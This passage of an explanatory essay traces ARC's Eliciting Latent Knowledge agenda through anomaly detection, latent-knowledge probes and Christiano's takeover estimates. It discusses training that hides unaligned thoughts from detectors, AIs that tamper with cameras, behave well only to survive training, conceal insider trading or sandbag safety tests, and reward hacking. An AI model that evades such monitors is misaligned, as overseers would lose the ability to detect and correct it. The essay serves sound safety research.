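Christiano answered that concrete does not mean formal, and that existing strategies fail for reasons people can describe, such as a mismatch between human and AI concepts. He knew of no strategy that avoided all of those problems and failed only because of a sharp left turn, so he did not think the idea of a sharp left turn came from a pattern of observed failures. He compared his critics to someone who tells a cryptographer not to fix a known weakness because the real difficulty is that security is hard. Wentworth appears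 to have largely accepted this. Christiano's argument is a good defence of how ARC chooses problems, although nobody can tell from a list of known failures how many unknown ones remain.

### Training against the reporter

Lethality 27 is also a problem for the plan that Soares criticised. Yudkowsky argues there that training a system against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly makes its thoughts more aligned and partly makes the unaligned ones harder to detect. Both effects reduce the number of warnings the developer sees.

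Suppose an AI considers 10,000 plans, of which 100 are harmful, and the reporter identifies 90 of the harmful ones. If training removes those 90, 10 harmful plans remain among 9,910, and the share of harmful plans falls from 1% to about 0.1%. This is an improvement, but the reporter now flags no plans, even though 10 are harmful. Further training could make plans like those 10 more common if they score well.

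A developer could keep the reporter out of training and use it only as an alarm. In lethality 26, Yudkowsky argues that knowing a medium-strength system is planning to kill people does not enable its developers to build a high-strength system that isn't planning to, and that a less careful company may go ahead anyway. An alarm is still valuable if it persuades people to stop.

ARC's standard covers lethality 27 only in part. If a reporter always told people what the AI knew about the diamond, there would be no errors on that question for training to exploit. But Yudkowsky is writing about unaligned thoughts, and ARC's problem excluded questions about what an AI is trying to do. An AI waiting for a chance to take power might still answer every question about the vault correctly.

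Christiano replies with his general objection that Yudkowsky dismisses lines of research too early. His example in disagreement 13 is training with interpretability tools, which read a network's internal workings. In disagreement 14 he accepts that interpretability looks hard and that many people are too optimistic about it, but he considers Yudkowsky unreasonably pessimistic for someone mostly unfamiliar with the field. He does not explain in either disagreement how to train against a reporter without weakening it.

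### Checking what an AI proposes

Yudkowsky also argues, in lethalities 28 to 30, that people cannot make a powerful AI safe by checking its proposals, because the AI considers options they would never think of and the world is too complicated for them to trace the consequences of its outputs. He writes that if people could fully understand an AI's plan in advance, the AI would have to be much weaker than they are in that domain.

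The critical reviewer of Christiano's post agreed with him that checking an idea is easier than producing it and that Yudkowsky fails to acknowledge this, but doubted that developers could build a safe method on that advantage. One proposal, factored cognition, divides a task into steps small enough for people to check separately, which also gives the AI less opportunity to manipulate any one checker. This works for formal proofs because fixed rules determine whether each line is valid. The reviewer argued that general reasoning, by contrast, depends on experiments and on building new models of the world. People may have to learn an unfamiliar way of thinking before they can judge a long informal argument, and they can't learn it from any one small piece of the argument.

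A working reporter would avoid much of this difficulty, because people could ask what a plan would do to the diamond without following the reasoning behind it. The objection matters more while developers are training the reporter. If they rely on assistants that break hard questions into small pieces to produce correct labels, they won't have correct labels for questions whose reasoning can't be broken down that way.

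The reviewer had also described Yudkowsky as hoping to solve alignment on paper, which Yudkowsky denied in a reply. He expects neither theory nor experiments on weak, safe systems to be enough, and wants humanity to stop and increase human intelligence before proceeding. By that standard, even an ELK strategy with no known counterexample would be too risky to rely on for a dangerous system. Neither he nor Soares appears to have published further criticism of ELK itself in 2025 or 2026.

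## November 2022 to December 2026: what became of ELK

ARC's favourite idea in its 2021 report was to look at why a reporter's answers are consistent. Over the next year it moved almost all its research to a version of that idea, and in November 2022 it described the new plan in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Under this plan, developers check whether the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond for the same reason as it did in training, instead of training a reporter to say where the diamond is.

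### The normal reason for a safe diamond

Developers first collect situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does. The predictor's forecasts for these situations share a specific pattern. Millions of pixels form a diamond that looks consistent from different camera angles and keeps its shape and place from frame to frame. Something in the network's weights, its adjustable numbers, must produce that pattern.

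The next step is to find a mechanistic explanation, which derives the pattern from the weights and the kind of input, without relying on samples of the output. If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation might be that cameras record light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms.

The predictor then receives a new plan and again forecasts a safe-looking diamond. An algorithm checks whether the explanation from training also covers this forecast. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same only because the fake reflects light in the same way. The diamond's atoms did not stay in place, so the explanation from training no longer applies and the algorithm flags the plan. ARC argues that even a copy accurate to the last atom would fail the check. A diamond normally keeps its structure because small disturbances cannot break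 it, whereas here an enormous disturbance happened to produce the same structure.

This method would not need error-free raters, because it never trains a network to reproduce their answers. It does require that bad causes, such as fakes and hacked cameras, account for less than some small share of the training cases in which the diamond looks safe. The algorithm considers every set of mechanisms that still explains nearly all the training cases, and accepts a new plan only if each of those sets also explains the forecast for that plan.

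Suppose the algorithm can ignore up to 2% of the cases in the earlier set of 10,000 clips, in which raters marked 100 perfect fakes as "safe". Suppose also that real diamonds staying put explain 99% of the clips and fakes explain 1%. A selection without the fakes still explains enough of the clips, but it cannot explain a new theft that uses a fake, so the algorithm flags the theft. Honest plans pass because the algorithm never considers a selection without the real diamonds, which would explain only 1% of the clips.

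The same 100 errors that pushed the reporter towards the human simulator do no harm here, even if a short rule predicts all of them, as in lethality 20. But the errors have to be rare. If fakes made up 5% of the clips, an explanation that left them out would cover only 95% of the clips, and the algorithm would have to treat fakes as normal. Developers therefore need a trustworthy limit on how common the raters' mistakes are, but they don't need to find the mistakes.

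The drawback is false alarms. If guards chasing off thieves account for 1% of the clips, the algorithm can ignore that mechanism as well, and it will flag the next successful chase. ARC considered such cases manageable. It worried more about good behaviour that never occurred in training, since a new way of protecting the diamond could look as abnormal as a hacked camera.

ARC tentatively proposed using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Both readings trace back to the single fact that the diamond is safe, whatever keeps it safe, unless a robber has faked each one. ARC postponed the details because it lacked an adequate definition of an explanation, and it warned that there was a good chance nobody could find the explanations by this plan or any other.

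The plan went further than ELK in one respect, because ARC hoped anomaly detection could also catch an AI that behaved well only to survive training. Such an AI's answers vary with its beliefs about the world during training, but a different mechanism produces them once it turns on its developers, because they then vary with its strategy.

### Reading a language model's beliefs

ARC mostly left experiments to others. It recommended testing anomaly detection before working on ELK directly, because existing models "don't pose hard instances of ELK". Other researchers have still tried to infer language models' beliefs from their internal activity, with some success.

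*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns et al., 2022) introduced a method for extracting answers from a model's internal activity without any human labels. The method completes each yes-or-no question once with "yes" and once with "no", and records the network's activity for both versions. It then searches for a direction in that activity that behaves like a truth value, so that if one version gets a probability of 90%, the other gets about 10%. Across six models and ten sets of questions, this method was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly. It also stayed accurate when the prompt led a model to give wrong answers.

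Without labels, there are no labelling errors to learn. But consistency is a weak test of truth, because a direction that works like ARC's human simulator would also pass it.

Mallen and colleagues imitated ELK more closely in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They used 12 sets of questions to train models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, and tested whether these could recover the right answer while the model gave the wrong one. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one. The best probe closed 89% of the gap between prompts with truthful answers and prompts with untruthful ones, and 75% on questions harder than those it was trained on. An anomaly detector distinguished untruthful from truthful behaviour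 with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

By 2025 researchers were testing probes on larger models and less artificial lies. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) describes a probe trained on simple examples of honesty and deception in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers tested it on responses in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. The probe's AUROC, a measure of how well it separated honest from deceptive responses, was between 0.96 and 0.999, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary chats raised a false alarm, it caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses. At that rate a million ordinary chats would produce 10,000 false alarms, and the researchers judged the probe too weak to be a robust defence.

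These results are good evidence that present models often represent the truth in a form that a simple probe can find, even when their output is false. This is relevant to how useful ELK-like tools are today, but it is much weaker evidence about the worst case, because the researchers knew the right answers in all these experiments. A probe that had learned "what a well-informed person would say" would have scored just as well as one that had learned "what the model knows". To distinguish the two, researchers would need questions that the model gets right and every person gets wrong, but they would have no correct answers to score the probes against.

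The simulator becomes the simpler program only when the predictor is large, so ARC sees little reason for training to produce it in small test problems. Optimists and pessimists about worst-case ELK should both expect success on those problems, so they could have learned much only from a failure.

### Matolcsi's obstacles

Two and a half years after announcing its work on anomaly detection, ARC still had no algorithm for it. In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (May 2025), Jacob Hilton of ARC drew attention to three posts criticizing the agenda by David Matolcsi, a researcher who had left ARC in January. Matolcsi gave the full plan roughly no chance of working and wrote that his former colleagues usually gave it 10 to 20%.

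He worried most about where an explanation should stop. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words go together in its training data, and nothing inside the network explains the fact further. An explanation has to take some such facts as given, but if it also takes "this model behaves well when people ask it to" as given, it leaves out what developers need to understand. Yet a search for deeper explanations can also go too far. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity links them, and the search could use all its resources rediscovering Newton's law of gravity.

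Explaining an outcome by purpose can mislead in a related way. People explain full supermarket shelves by saying that competent staff want them full. The same kind of explanation for the vault is "a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond", which is true both of an AI that guards the diamond and of one that hacks the cameras.

Matolcsi also thought false alarms would be far more common than ARC expected. He imagined a robber who attacks with a swarm of tiny robots and an AI that defeats them with a swarm of its own. The diamond is safe, but not for the usual reason. He suspected that even an unfamiliar model of drill might set off the alarm, while others at ARC expected false alarms only from stranger events. Neither side could show it was right without an algorithm.

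ARC's answer was that tampering is fragile. If half the actions in an honest defence are deleted, the robber may get the diamond, but all the cameras will agree that it has gone. If half the actions in a tampering plan are deleted, one camera may show a diamond and another an empty pedestal. Matolcsi liked the idea but found several holes in it:

- The number of ways to delete actions grows exponentially with the length of the plan.
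- An AI could hire people to do the tampering, and a half-finished hiring plan need not leave the cameras in disagreement.
- If the robber also attacks the cameras, an honest AI has to defend them, and half a defence leaves some cameras hacked and others not. The method would then flag the honest AI.

ARC had no solution to the last of these. Matolcsi also doubted the hope about deceptive AIs, because an AI that always does whatever brings it the most power has the same reason to behave well in training as to betray its developers later.

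By 2026 ARC had a bolder answer to the worry about where to stop explaining. It now aims to explain everything a network computes and to take only facts about the data as given, preferring simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a learner that prefers simple facts would not adopt it. ARC lacked such a clear principle when Matolcsi left, but it has yet to test this one on a network trained on real-world data. The principle also doesn't resolve his robot swarm example.

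### Competing with random samples

ARC meanwhile chose a goal that was easier to measure. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes ELK as sensible philosophy that was hard to translate into experiments on current models. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (November 2025) sets out the new goal, which does lead to experiments, as the matching sampling principle. Under this principle, a method that reads a network's weights should be able to estimate the network's average behaviour at least as well as running it on random inputs.

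The practical aim is to estimate how often an AI would do something catastrophic. Suppose a detector labels an output catastrophic only when three conditions hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. If the conditions are independent, the chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so developers would need to run the AI about 10¹⁸ times to see a single case. If they knew this structure, they could instead estimate the probability of each condition separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the results.

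This shortcut works only if the three conditions are independent. An AI that had decided to cause harm might bring about all three together, and the chance could then be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. The explanation therefore has to capture how the network's parts interact. ARC expects it to be as large as the network and just as unreadable for people, so an algorithm would read it instead.

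More exactly, the principle is that every type of network has an estimator, and every network of that type has an explanation no longer than roughly its own list of weights. Given the explanation and the time needed for N runs, the estimator should have an average squared error no greater than that of N random samples, which is the variance of the output divided by N. For an output that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the variance is 0.25, so 10,000 samples typically miss the true average by about half a percentage point, and the estimator must do at least as well. It must also answer randomly chosen questions about the network, because otherwise the explanation could just contain the answer to the one question.

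The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", a word ARC has not formally defined. Suppose a network outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Sampling would suggest that it always outputs 1, but a mechanistic estimator assumes nothing about the untested inputs without a reason based on the network's structure. This makes the approach relevant to lethality 17, where two networks behave identically throughout training and differ afterwards.

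ARC hopes to build the explanation during training, using no more computation than the training itself. That could double the total computation, so the goal is less ambitious than in 2021, when ARC wanted a solution to ELK to need only a little extra.

Progress has been limited to very simple networks. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had an algorithm that matched sampling on networks with random weights, and partial results for a two-layer network in which only the second layer had been trained. In 2026 ARC launched a public contest to improve its methods for random networks. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it has no latent knowledge to elicit. These results support the principle in its easiest cases, but almost all the work of extending it to trained models remains.

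### Winer's account of the plan in 2026

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Michael Winer gave his personal view of where this leaves ELK. In the plan he lays out, developers watch a network's training and record each new piece of structure as it appears. They pass the record to an estimator, which calculates the chance of catastrophic behaviour, and train the network until that chance is acceptably small.

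Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. A finished network might be just as opaque, which is why watching the training matters. If the record grows during training, it gains each fact when the network does, so a harmful plan that relied on science unknown to people would still raise the estimate. This is the nearest thing in the current plan to the direct translator, though it gives a probability rather than answers to questions. It is unclear whether it would cover what a model works out after training and keeps in its own notes, a case that a commenter raised with Christiano in 2022.

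Anomaly detection is now optional and "mostly on the back burner". Winer still thinks it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, where a system earns reward by exploiting flaws in how developers measure success. But he writes that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he cannot begin to say how it would work. This largely supports Matolcsi's complaint, even though Winer remains committed to the research.

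Even with a perfect estimator, ARC would still have to specify what to estimate. Winer calls the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good "a real technical problem, not a philosophical aside". ELK's vault example poses the same problem, with a camera in place of the user. He says that ARC has spent very little time on it recently and considers it the most neglected part of the agenda. ARC is trying to find explanations first because it cannot say much about using them until it can find them, but this postpones ELK's original question until the rest of the plan succeeds.

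### Christiano's odds

Christiano had left ARC to lead AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He returned as ARC's executive director in 2026 and gave his reasons in *Returning to ARC*. He estimates a 20 to 30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. By "break down" he means that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over.

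In the other 70 to 80% of worlds, existing methods could work in principle, but he thinks it fairly likely that developers would apply them too poorly and lose control anyway. One commenter doubted that there was much to scale up, since most of what companies call alignment looked to him like ordinary training with hand-adjusted rewards.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He sees the plan as depending on two assumptions. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that a search can find those explanations about as easily as training finds the behaviour. Counting smaller benefits too, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might cut a 20% risk of takeover to 19.6%. If the plan is going to fail, he sees a significant chance of finding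 out within 6 to 12 months.

These figures are one person's judgement. He published them while recruiting for the project, which may have given him a reason to be optimistic, but they are modest. They aren't directly comparable to his 2021 estimate of 50%, which was the probability that a full solution to ELK exists, with no deadline for finding it.

The deadline has since become Christiano's main concern. He cited "the continued difficulty of alignment" in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (September 2026) as one reason to fear an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 16 November, he put the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%. He also estimated a roughly one in three chance that developers would build superintelligence in that time if they did not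 slow down.

Patel thinks that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. On his account, the hope is that AI systems will solve the problem themselves while they are rapidly improving. People would then have to judge whether an AI's solution is good or only looks good, possibly with no working form of ELK to help.
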